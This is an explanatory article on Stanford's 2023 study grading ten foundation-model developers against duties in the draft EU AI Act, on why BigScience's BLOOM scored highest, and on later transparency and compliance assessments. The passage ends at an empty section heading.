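# BLOOM's top score in Stanford's 2023 study of compliance with the draft EU AI Act

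## The draft law, the ten developers and BLOOM

In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University graded ten AI developers against twelve duties in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. BLOOM, an open language model from the BigScience research collaboration, came first with 36 points out of 48.

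The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, had not yet passed when the four researchers graded the ten developers. They took the duties from one institution's version of the text.

### The AI Act in June 2023

An EU law usually starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle a common text in meetings called trilogues.

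The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Council fixed its negotiating position in December 2022. On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to committee for the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Legal commentators in the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) expected a final text before the end of that year. Parliament adopted the negotiated text on 13 March 2024 (European Parliament, 2024). That text replaced the June 2023 version, called the Parliament draft here, which therefore was never binding.

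The Commission, the Council and Parliament had treated models such as BLOOM quite differently. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and five other organisations compared the three texts in a position paper of 26 July 2023, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (below, the coalition paper). They point out that the rules in the Commission's proposal covered only high-risk AI systems, so they did not apply to a model until somebody built it into such a system. The Council added a category of "general purpose AI systems", which could include a pre-trained model even if its developers offered it as open-source software. Parliament wrote a new article for what it called foundation models. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable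 to a wide range of tasks.

The new article was Article 28b. Before making a foundation model available, its provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the suitability of the sources and on bias;
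- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, once the EU had published any, and design the model so that its energy use could be logged;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on the model;
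- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. If the model was for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, the provider also had to meet transparency rules, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data.

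Annex VIII, Section C, listed what a provider would have to enter in the database. Besides names and addresses, this included the model's data sources, its capabilities and limitations, the foreseeable risks and the measures against them, the computing power and training time, the results of benchmarks and of internal and external tests, and the member states where the model was available. The provider would also have to explain why any remaining risks had not been mitigated. Several of the duties that Bommasani and colleagues graded come from this list, which suited outside graders because they could check whether a developer had published the information.

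Article 28b itself was much looser. Open Future, a European organisation that also signed the coalition paper, complained in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* that the article uses the word "appropriate" six times. Anyone grading a developer against it first had to decide what counted as appropriate.

Parliament's draft included an exemption that open-source developers had hoped for, but it did not cover foundation models. Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless a provider placed them on the market as part of a high-risk system or certain other regulated systems. Its last sentence withheld the exemption from foundation models, and the first paragraph of Article 28b applied the duties to them even "under free and open source licences". The draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law,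 suggested otherwise. According to the coalition paper, Recital 12b meant that developing AI components together, or hosting them on an open repository, did not count as placing them on the market. However, Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* states that the recitals seem to spare open models on a repository but the binding text does not. Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the safer reading is that a model like BLOOM came under Article 28b.

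### The study and its ten providers

Bommasani, Klyman, Zhang and Liang published their study on 15 June 2023, the day after the vote. They did the work at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, whose researchers had coined the term "foundation model" two years earlier. They extracted 22 requirements for providers from the Parliament draft and graded providers on the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. They assessed each provider's flagship model. All ten models generate text except Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

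| Provider | Model | Access in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Through the developer's service |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | Through the developer's service |
| Anthropic | Claude | Through the developer's service |
| Cohere | Command | Through the developer's service |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | Weights open to download |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Through the developer's service |
| Hugging Face/BigScience | BLOOM | Weights open to download |
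| Meta | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Through the developer's service |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | Weights open to download |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, so other people can run, study and alter the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop them. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to its servers and get back only the output. This lets the developer monitor what users do and cut them off. Bommasani and colleagues name GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and LLaMA as examples of broadly open release, and PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude as examples of restricted or closed release.

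They add that release strategies "are not binary and exist on a spectrum", and even the three open examples differ in how open they are. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, published GPT-NeoX with its training data and training code. BLOOM falls between the two. Anyone may download it, but the licence sets conditions, and BigScience could share only part of the training data.

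### BLOOM

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the model. The model has 176 billion parameters (essentially its weights), about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Like GPT-3, it generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The BigScience researchers wanted to give the public a kind of model that, until then, mostly large companies had built and kept private, and they wanted it to work in languages other than English.

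BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, a 1.61-terabyte collection of 498 datasets covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English makes up about 30 per cent of the collection, followed by simplified Chinese, French and Spanish, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, contributes about 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. The project began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any group of three or more fluent participants could then propose another if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing of its text.

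Participants picked most of the sources by hand and asked for permission where they could, as with articles from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Hand-picking did not yield enough text for a model of this size, so 38 per cent of ROOTS comes from OSCAR, a corpus that other researchers had drawn from a general crawl of the web. BigScience kept the sources apart until late in the processing so that it could trace each one. It offers direct access to 223 of the 498 datasets; licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians prevented direct access to the rest.

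GENCI, the French state's agency for high-performance computing, awarded BigScience a grant to use Jean Zay, a supercomputer at a national research centre. Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors and used 1,082,990 hours of computing time. BLOOM was a respectable model for its day. Given one worked example, it matched or beat Meta's similar-sized OPT on a set of English language tests, but it generally trailed OPT without one.

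More than 1,200 people registered as participants in BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, but registration only gave them access to its communication channels. Le Scao and colleagues write that "hundreds" contributed directly to something the project released. Participants came from 38 countries, the largest group from the United States, and organised themselves into 30 working groups. They included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

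Le Scao and colleagues list Rishi Bommasani, later the first author of the Stanford study, among the more than one hundred people who worked on BLOOM's dataset. The connection is slight but relevant, because Bommasani was one of the two people who scored every provider, and data disclosure was among the things they scored. Klyman, the other scorer, is not on the list and graded independently of him.

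BigScience released BLOOM with a model card, a document that describes the model's technical details, intended uses and limits. The source code is under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, while the weights are under a Responsible AI License that BigScience developed for BLOOM. This licence lets anyone use the model for free but contains 13 restrictions on use, which the drafters based on the model card and the project's ethical charter. Its terms also cover what people make from BLOOM, for example by training it further or by using its output to train another model. The restrictions later mattered in the argument over whether BLOOM was open source under the law.

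### Who was BLOOM's provider?

The Act uses "provider" to mean the organisation that develops a model and makes it available in the EU. For most of the ten entries, this is clearly the named company. The provider is harder to identify for EleutherAI, which worked as a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and harder still for BLOOM.

Bommasani and colleagues call the provider "Hugging Face/BigScience", which press reports shortened to Hugging Face. Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience coordinated the development, and that the project grew out of a joint effort by its "founding members", Hugging Face and the French language-technology research community. The coalition paper, which Hugging Face signed, gives the company a still smaller part. It describes a year-long workshop made possible by a grant of computing time on a French public computer and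 "supported by companies including Hugging Face".

These descriptions do not contradict one another, but the differences would have mattered to a regulator. Article 28b required a provider to run a quality management system and keep the documentation for ten years, while BigScience lasted about one year. An authority looking for the provider would probably have turned to Hugging Face, which had helped to start the project, still existed, and hosted the weights. Hosting alone might not have made the company a provider, given Recital 12b's wording on open repositories. The authority would have had to rely on the company's role in developing BLOOM, but Hugging Face was one of many contributors, including academic researchers and volunteers with no common employer.

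The double name in the study is fairer because the 36 points are for one model and how a large collaboration documented it. Bommasani and colleagues did not grade Hugging Face's other models or its hosting business.

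## How the study turned legal duties into points

The Parliament draft set duties but gave no scale for measuring how well providers met them, so Bommasani and colleagues wrote a scoring rubric for each duty they graded. They published the method, the scores and a justification for each score in a Stanford repository named EUAIActJune15.

### From 22 requirements to 12

Bommasani and colleagues searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, followed up the references in the passages they found, and then read all 349 pages in order. This gave them 22 requirements, most of them from Article 28b and Annex VIII. They dropped ten, for five reasons:

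- **Ill-defined before the Act applies (five):** registering the model in the EU database, ensuring compliance before release, running a quality management system, building in safeguards against illegal output, and achieving "appropriate levels" of performance, safety and the other qualities in Article 28b.
- **Trivial (two):** giving the provider's name and giving the model's name.
- **Too early (one):** keeping the documentation for ten years, which was longer than foundation models had existed.
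- **Superseded (one):** following general principles such as human oversight, privacy and fairness. Under the draft, providers of foundation models would meet these principles through their more specific duties.
- **Overlapping (one):** making sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system. This is close to the duty to disclose machine-generated content, which the researchers kept.

Bommasani and colleagues admit in a footnote that they left out "a few of the most substantive requirements". They could not assess these from outside, mainly because providers disclosed too little and there were no established standards. They write that the scores therefore understate how hard it would be to comply with all 22 requirements. They do not name the substantive duties, but the safeguards against illegal output and the "appropriate levels" are the most likely candidates. A grader would have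 to test the model thoroughly or inspect the company to judge either. Hugging Face later objected to some of the excluded duties.

Most of the 12 remaining requirements concern information, and the graders looked only at what was public. This suited the Annex VIII items, which providers would have had to publish anyway, but worked less well for things a provider can do or share in private. A company that screened its training data carefully but published nothing about it would score 0 for data governance, and the graders could not see documentation that a company gave only to its customers.

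### The rubrics

Each requirement was worth 0 to 4 points. The repository's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* labels six of the twelve rubrics "additive": data sources, compute, energy, risks and mitigations, evaluations, and testing. In an additive rubric, a provider earns points for separate items, so it can miss one and still earn the others. For compute, a provider earns one point for the model's size, one for the training time and hardware, one for the total number of calculations in training, and one for context, such as who supplied the computers.

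Five other rubrics are graded, meaning the grader picks the level that best describes the whole disclosure. For copyrighted data, silence earns 0, a vague acknowledgement earns 1, "some grounded discussion" earns 2 or 3, and a detailed separation of copyrighted from other data earns 4. The graders had to decide for themselves what separated a 2 from a 3. The rubric for member states is also graded but has only the levels 0, 2 and 4.

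The rubric for machine-generated content combines the two designs. A provider earns 1 to 3 points for disclosing, on services it controls, that content is machine-generated. It earns one more point for having a method, such as a watermark, that identifies the content elsewhere.

The table shows what earned full marks for each duty and what became of that duty in the final Act. "Authorities" means the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and "developers" means downstream developers, the companies that build on a model. "Systemic-risk models" are those the Act regulates more strictly because of their capabilities and reach.

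| Group | Requirement | What earned 4 points | In the final Act | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Training stages, with the size and specific origin of each source | Kept | Public (summary), authorities, developers |
| Data | Data governance | An explicit rule that data must pass governance measures | Reduced to documenting how the provider selected and checked the data | Authorities; developers in part |
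| Data | Copyrighted data | Detailed separation of copyrighted from other data | Replaced by a summary of all training content and a copyright policy | Public (summary only) |
| Compute | Compute | Model size, training time and hardware, number of calculations, context | Kept | Authorities; developers for model size |
| Compute | Energy | Energy use, emissions, method of measurement, efforts to reduce them | Kept for energy use, dropped for emissions | Authorities |
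| Model | Capabilities and limitations | Detailed discussion based on evaluations or examples | Kept | Developers |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | Risks, mitigations, how well these work, why other risks cannot be mitigated | Duty to assess and mitigate, for systemic-risk models only | Authorities, for serious incidents |
| Model | Evaluations | Accuracy, unintentional harms, intentional harms, other factors such as robustness | Results kept; duty to evaluate to set standards for systemic-risk models only | Authorities |
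| Model | Testing | Internal tests, outside evaluations, outside attempts to make the model fail | Kept; adversarial testing for systemic-risk models only | Authorities |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Disclosure in the provider's own service and a way to identify the content elsewhere | Moved to the rules for AI systems | Public |
| Deployment | Member states | Practice in each member state, including any differences | Dropped | Nobody |
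| Deployment | Downstream documentation | A clear way of getting documentation to developers | Kept | Developers |

Bommasani and colleagues based the rubrics on their own expertise, and some were stricter than the draft Act. Annex VIII required a list of the member states where the model was available, but a plain list earned only half marks. Other rubrics were more lenient. The draft required providers to use only datasets under appropriate governance, but a provider could earn 2 or 3 points for describing some specific governance procedures. Another team could have written different rubrics from the same articles, and some of the scores would have changed.

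### The same duties in the final Act

In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues compared the final Act with the Parliament draft on the day the Act entered into force, 1 August 2024. They found that the two texts largely agree on what providers must disclose but differ on who receives it. The draft emphasised disclosure to the public, while the final Act has only one public disclosure duty specific to general-purpose AI models. That duty is to publish a summary of training content, and the summary no longer singles out copyrighted material.

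Most of the other information goes into technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must give this to the authorities "upon request", so they may never see it. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including the origin of the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has a shorter list for downstream developers, which leaves out energy consumption and computing resources (apart from model size). Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless their model carries systemic risk.

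The duties on risk changed most. In the draft, they applied to every provider. In the final Act, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires only providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks and carry out adversarial testing. By default, these are models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Bommasani and colleagues cited estimates in 2024 that eight models had reached this threshold, and BLOOM was not among them.

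The final Act therefore requires public evidence for only three of the study's twelve requirements: data sources, copyrighted data (in part) and machine-generated content. For the rest, an outside team repeating the 2023 study would depend on what providers chose to publish.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties almost unchanged. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 53 to 55. Only one affects the twelve requirements, and it concerns machine-generated content. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission, general-purpose models that were on the market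 before August 2025, as BLOOM was, have until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties.

### A worked example: BLOOM's energy use

The energy rubric is additive, and most of the evidence for BLOOM is in one paper. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, was published in November 2022, seven months before the Stanford study.

The first point is for energy use. The 1,082,990 hours of computing time for BLOOM's training count each graphics processor separately. The processors have a maximum power rating of 400 watts, or 0.4 kilowatts, and observations during training showed them working at close to full capacity. Luccioni and colleagues therefore multiplied the two figures:

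1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

The second point is for emissions. The French electricity grid emitted about 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. This gives:

433,196 kWh × 57 g = about 24.7 tonnes

Luccioni and colleagues then added 14.6 tonnes for the electricity the computing centre used to keep its equipment running and cooled, and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the servers and processors. The total was 50.5 tonnes.

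BLOOM also meets the test for the third point, which requires a discussion of how the provider measured these figures, including details such as where the computers were. The paper names the Jean Zay cluster, explains each step of the calculation, and states which parts are estimates. For example, the researchers relied on the processors' power rating because they could not track actual power use throughout training.

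The fourth point is for discussing ways to reduce energy use or emissions, which the paper covers less fully. It attributes BLOOM's low emissions largely to the French grid, and a footnote mentions that some of the cluster's heat goes to a heating and cooling network on the Paris-Saclay campus. A generous grader would accept this as a discussion of mitigation, but a strict one might object that both are features of the computing centre and that the paper does not present them as steps BigScience took to reduce its footprint. BLOOM has a clear claim to three points and a reasonable claim to the fourth.

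Article 28b of the draft required providers to save and log energy but not to publish their emissions, while the energy rubric is almost entirely about disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 502 tonnes, about 20 times as much as training BLOOM, but a provider would earn the same point for reporting 502 tonnes as for reporting 25.

Providers could also earn all four points without reporting on a model's whole life. Luccioni and colleagues attributed only about 37 per cent of the emissions from electricity used for BigScience's computing to the final training run, and most of the rest to smaller trial models. They also measured BLOOM in use, answering about 558 requests an hour on 16 processors, and estimated emissions of about 19 kilograms a day.

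The final Act takes a similar approach to the first step of the calculation. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources used. The method is still under discussion. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted developers on how to measure energy use in training and operation.

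### Two graders and a panel

Bommasani and Klyman's independent grading produced 120 pairs of scores, one for each provider on each requirement. They then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the matches two graders would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the graders agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

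Suppose two graders sort 20 disclosures into "adequate" and "inadequate". The first calls 10 adequate, and the second calls the same 10 and two more adequate. They agree on 18 of the 20, so p_o is 0.9. p_e is the product of the shares each grader called adequate (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) plus the product of the shares each called inadequate (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), which is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

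Bommasani and Klyman reached a kappa of 0.74, which they call "substantial" agreement. If each had used the five possible scores equally often, p_e would have been 0.2, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they gave the same score in about 95 of the 120 cases. The actual number depends on how they spread their scores, but they probably disagreed on about two dozen. The ordinary form of kappa also weights all disagreements equally, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts as much as one between 0 and 4.

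All four authors then settled the final scores in a panel discussion. The agreement between the first two graders is good evidence that they applied the rubrics consistently. It is not evidence that the rubrics interpret the law correctly, since two people can agree closely on a mistaken reading, especially one they helped write.

The Stanford researchers added up the twelve scores with equal weight, for a maximum of 48. This was the simplest choice because the draft did not rank the duties, but it has odd results. A provider could gain as much from explaining where in the EU it offered its model as from fully describing the model's risks. Data and compute together made up 20 of the 48 points, which favoured providers that were open about how they had built their models. BLOOM's total of 36 reflects the equal weighting as well as BigScience's documentation.

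Bommasani and colleagues thank eight people for feedback on the study, including Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Peter Cihon of the code-sharing platform GitHub. Hugging Face was one of the organisations assessed. The four authors decided BLOOM's score, and there is no evidence that Solaiman's feedback affected it.

### Current practice and compliance

Alex Engler, an AI policy researcher who also gave feedback, objected that current practice is not the same as compliance. A company might have kept its training data or energy use private because no law yet required it to publish them. A low score showed how much that company would have to change, not that it would break the law once the duties applied.

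Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their reading of the draft "is not genuine statutory interpretation" and that their assessments might differ from providers' compliance with the final Act. They also invited providers to respond to the scores. In the repository, they add that none of the analysis is legally binding. Harvard's Belfer Center, which reposted the study, described the chart of scores as showing "a proxy for compliance", a more cautious description than the title gives.

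Even so, the title is a question about whether providers comply with the draft, and the authors answer that they "largely do not". Engler's objection is valid against that wording, but it matters less for comparing the providers, because none of the ten was yet subject to the duties and the graders used the same rubrics for all of them.

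## Why BLOOM came first and closed developers scored lower

Unlike most other developers, BigScience had documented both how it built BLOOM and how well the model worked. Most closed developers had disclosed little about their data and computing, while the other open developers had published little about evaluation and testing.

### The scores

The table splits each total score among the study's four groups of requirements, with each group's maximum in brackets. The grades come from the study's results chart, which Aryan, Nain and colleagues reprinted in *The Costly Dilemma* (2023).

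| Model (developer) | Release | Data (12) | Compute (8) | Model (16) | Deployment (12) | Total (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (Hugging Face/BigScience) | Open | 11 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Open | 11 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | Closed | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Closed | 3 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Command (Cohere) | Closed | 6 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
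| Stable Diffusion v2 (Stability AI) | Open | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Approved researchers | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 (AI21 Labs) | Closed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | Closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The average was about 20 points, less than half the maximum. The next table compares BLOOM's twelve grades with those of GPT-4 and of Luminous, which came last. It also shows the higher of BLOOM's and GPT-4's grades for each requirement, which Bommasani and colleagues combined to argue that compliance was feasible.

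| Requirement | BLOOM | GPT-4 | Better of the two | Luminous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Data governance | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Copyrighted data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Compute | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Energy | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Capabilities and limitations | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Risks and mitigations | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Machine-generated content | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
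| Member states | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Downstream documentation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **25** | **42** | **5** |

Four of the 12 points BLOOM lost were for the member states requirement. The rubric gives a 0 on this requirement when a developer has not described its deployment practices in the EU at all. This was BLOOM's only zero, and every other model had more than one, as Greenberg notes in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* Closed developers earned all nine points that the panel awarded on this requirement. A company that sells access to its model can say where it does business, but anyone in any country could download BLOOM.

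BLOOM lost two points each on risks and testing. One of the risk points was for explaining why the remaining risks could not be mitigated, and Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten developers did this. The other was probably for showing how well the mitigations worked, since the rubric's other items are only lists of risks and mitigations. In Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, Kevin Klyman, one of the two graders, called this gap the study's most concerning finding. Without such evidence, he said, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

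BLOOM lost its last four points on copyrighted data, capabilities, evaluations and machine-generated content, one point on each. Its 3 out of 4 for copyrighted data was still a strong result, since GPT-NeoX earned 4 and the other eight models earned 0. No model scored higher than BLOOM's 3 on machine-generated content.

Luminous earned one point on each of five requirements and none on the other seven. Its developer, Aleph Alpha, had some standing in the industry. It had already secured a contract to supply Luminous for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise service, according to Techzine's *Research*.

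### Open and closed releases

Open and closed developers differed most clearly in their scores for data and compute, which together were worth 20 points. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX each earned 19, LLaMA 14 and Stable Diffusion 13. The best closed model, Cohere's Command, earned 7, and Claude and Jurassic-2 earned none.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that organisations that release models openly often value transparency in general, so they also tend to publish what went into the model. Closed models, they add, usually power a company's main products. Disclosing details of the training data may help competitors and, if the data includes copyrighted work, anyone suing the company. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it would not disclose the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation or how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale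 models".

Closed developers did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12 points. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the control a developer keeps when people can use its model only through its own service.

Closed models scored higher on deployment, but this pattern is much weaker than the one for data and compute. The six closed models averaged 6 points and the four others 4.5, but BLOOM's 7 matched Command's score and beat those of Claude, Jurassic-2 and Luminous. The closed models did worse on average on downstream documentation. Their advantage came from the requirements to disclose member states and to tell users that content was machine-generated, the second of which is easier for a company that runs the service.

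The ranking did not divide neatly between open and closed models. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX took the first two places, but PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Command all finished ahead of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. The three models that Bommasani and colleagues name as examples of open release (BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA) average 28.7 points, and their three closed examples (PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude) average 19.7. Without Claude's 7, the closed average rises to 26 and the gap shrinks from 9 points to less than 3.

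Counting all ten models makes the gap larger, with averages of 27 for open models and 15.8 for closed ones. But three of the closed models scored between 23 and 27, and the other three between 5 and 8, although all six developers offered access through their own services. Keeping the weights private therefore cannot explain the lowest scores. Claude earned 0 for downstream documentation, while Command and PaLM 2 earned 4. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that low scorers could copy the best developers that used a similar release strategy.

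BLOOM's lead over the closed models came entirely from data and compute. On the other 28 points, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each earned 22 and BLOOM earned 17. BLOOM led the open models for different reasons. LLaMA matched it on data sources, compute and energy but scored lower on almost everything else and finished 15 points behind. GPT-NeoX matched BLOOM's 19 points for data and compute but finished seven points behind, with five of those lost on risks, evaluations and testing.

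### Could one developer earn 42 points?

No developer came close to the maximum of 48, so Bommasani and colleagues asked whether full compliance was realistic. They added up the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's grades on each requirement and got 42, or 87.5 per cent. They argued that many developers could score in the high 30s or 40s through "meaningful, but plausible, changes", and that enforcing the twelve requirements would bring substantive but achievable change.

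Taking the best grade on each requirement from all ten developers gives 45 points out of 48, so for almost every point, at least one developer had already done the necessary work. This is a reasonable argument that developers know how to meet most of the requirements. The three points that nobody earned were for risks, testing and machine-generated content.

The argument is weaker when applied to what a single developer would be willing to do. BLOOM needed six more points to reach 42. Four were for better evaluation, testing and reporting, which cost money but are compatible with open release. The other two were for stating in which member states the developer permitted or prohibited use, which suits a downloadable model less well. OpenAI needed 17 more points, 16 of them for disclosing information about data and compute that it had decided to keep secret.

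Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure would be commercially feasible if developers acted collectively, under an industry standard or a law. With a common rule, no company would reveal its methods while its rivals kept theirs secret. Such a rule would not remove the risk of copyright claims, and disclosure might even increase it, so the researchers asked legislators, regulators and courts to clarify how copyright applies to training.

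### Developers' replies

The Axios and Techzine reports and The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* include no reply from any of the three lowest scorers.

Two of the three, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha, disclosed more within a year, when they submitted reports on their practices for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader Stanford assessment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly half their points came from previously unpublished information. AI21 Labs gave figures for training compute, energy and emissions, on which Jurassic-2 had scored nothing in June 2023. It estimated energy use at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than the training of BLOOM had used. The 2024 reports support the claim that disclosure was feasible, but AI21 Labs did not disclose its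 compute, energy or emissions figures in 2025, which suggests that voluntary disclosure may not last.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The same Stanford centre published the first edition of the index in October 2023. It used 100 indicators of transparency instead of the draft law's duties: 32 on the resources used to build a model, 33 on the model itself and 35 on its distribution and use. Developers could contest their scores before publication.

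Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54 points, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, came second with 53, as Fortune (2023) reported. GPT-4 scored 48, Stable Diffusion 2 scored 47, PaLM 2 scored 40 and Claude 2 scored 36. BLOOMZ scored no points on risks or mitigations, also one of BLOOM's weaker areas in June. The open developers still did well, but BigScience no longer had a large lead.

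EleutherAI published a critique of the index, written by people who had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions involved in it. They argued that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial service. By their count, more than ten indicators made no sense for a research model that anyone could download. For example, Hugging Face could not know how many people BLOOMZ affected, and monitoring its users to find out would have breached their trust. The critics also thought the index undervalued openness, since access to the weights and training data was worth only three points in 100.

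Some of their objections concerned plain errors. The index marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, although that information was in the paper linked from its documentation. The critics also counted at least seven points that BLOOMZ wrongly lost because the graders did not accept its licence as a usage policy. When they scored BLOOMZ themselves, they gave it 85 per cent.

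The Stanford team had replied to one complaint before the critique appeared, saying it would award points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics answered that researchers should not have to disclaim in advance everything somebody might later ask about.

The 85 per cent figure comes from people with a stake in the model, who did not rescore every competitor in the same way. Still, the critique makes the order at the top doubtful, because Llama 2 led by a single point and one or two corrections could have reversed that order.

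In May 2024, the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because developers could submit previously unpublished information. The top score of 85 went to StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. In the 2025 edition, which used revised indicators, the average fell to about 41. Hugging Face was not among the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, so the index no longer allows a direct comparison.

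That edition gives further reason not to treat open weights as a sign of good documentation. Open developers still scored higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta, which had led the index in 2023, was now last among the six companies that appeared in all three editions.

### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI mostly tests how models behave. The university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. They translated the Act's requirements into technical ones and tested language models on benchmarks for those requirements, including prompts meant to draw out toxic text. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) combines requirements from all applicable parts of the Act, including those for high-risk systems, so its scope also differs from the Stanford study's.

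*Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* scored nine open models and three proprietary ones from 0 to 1, but did not include BLOOM. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus came first with 0.89, even though they lost marks on transparency. Every model scored at least 0.99 on privacy and data governance, while several did poorly on fairness and on security against attacks.

Anthropic's results show how much scores depend on what graders measure. The Stanford researchers gave Claude 7 of 48 points based on public documentation, while a later Claude model shared first place in COMPL-AI, which tested behaviour. Because the models were different, the results do not show how the original Claude would have performed on COMPL-AI. Small gaps in the COMPL-AI ranking may also be unreliable, because the overall scores in its reports on individual models do not match those in the paper.

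Reuters' *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* reported that the European Commission welcomed the project as "a first step" in turning the Act into technical requirements. Meta declined to comment on the results, and Alibaba, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

### Summaries of training data

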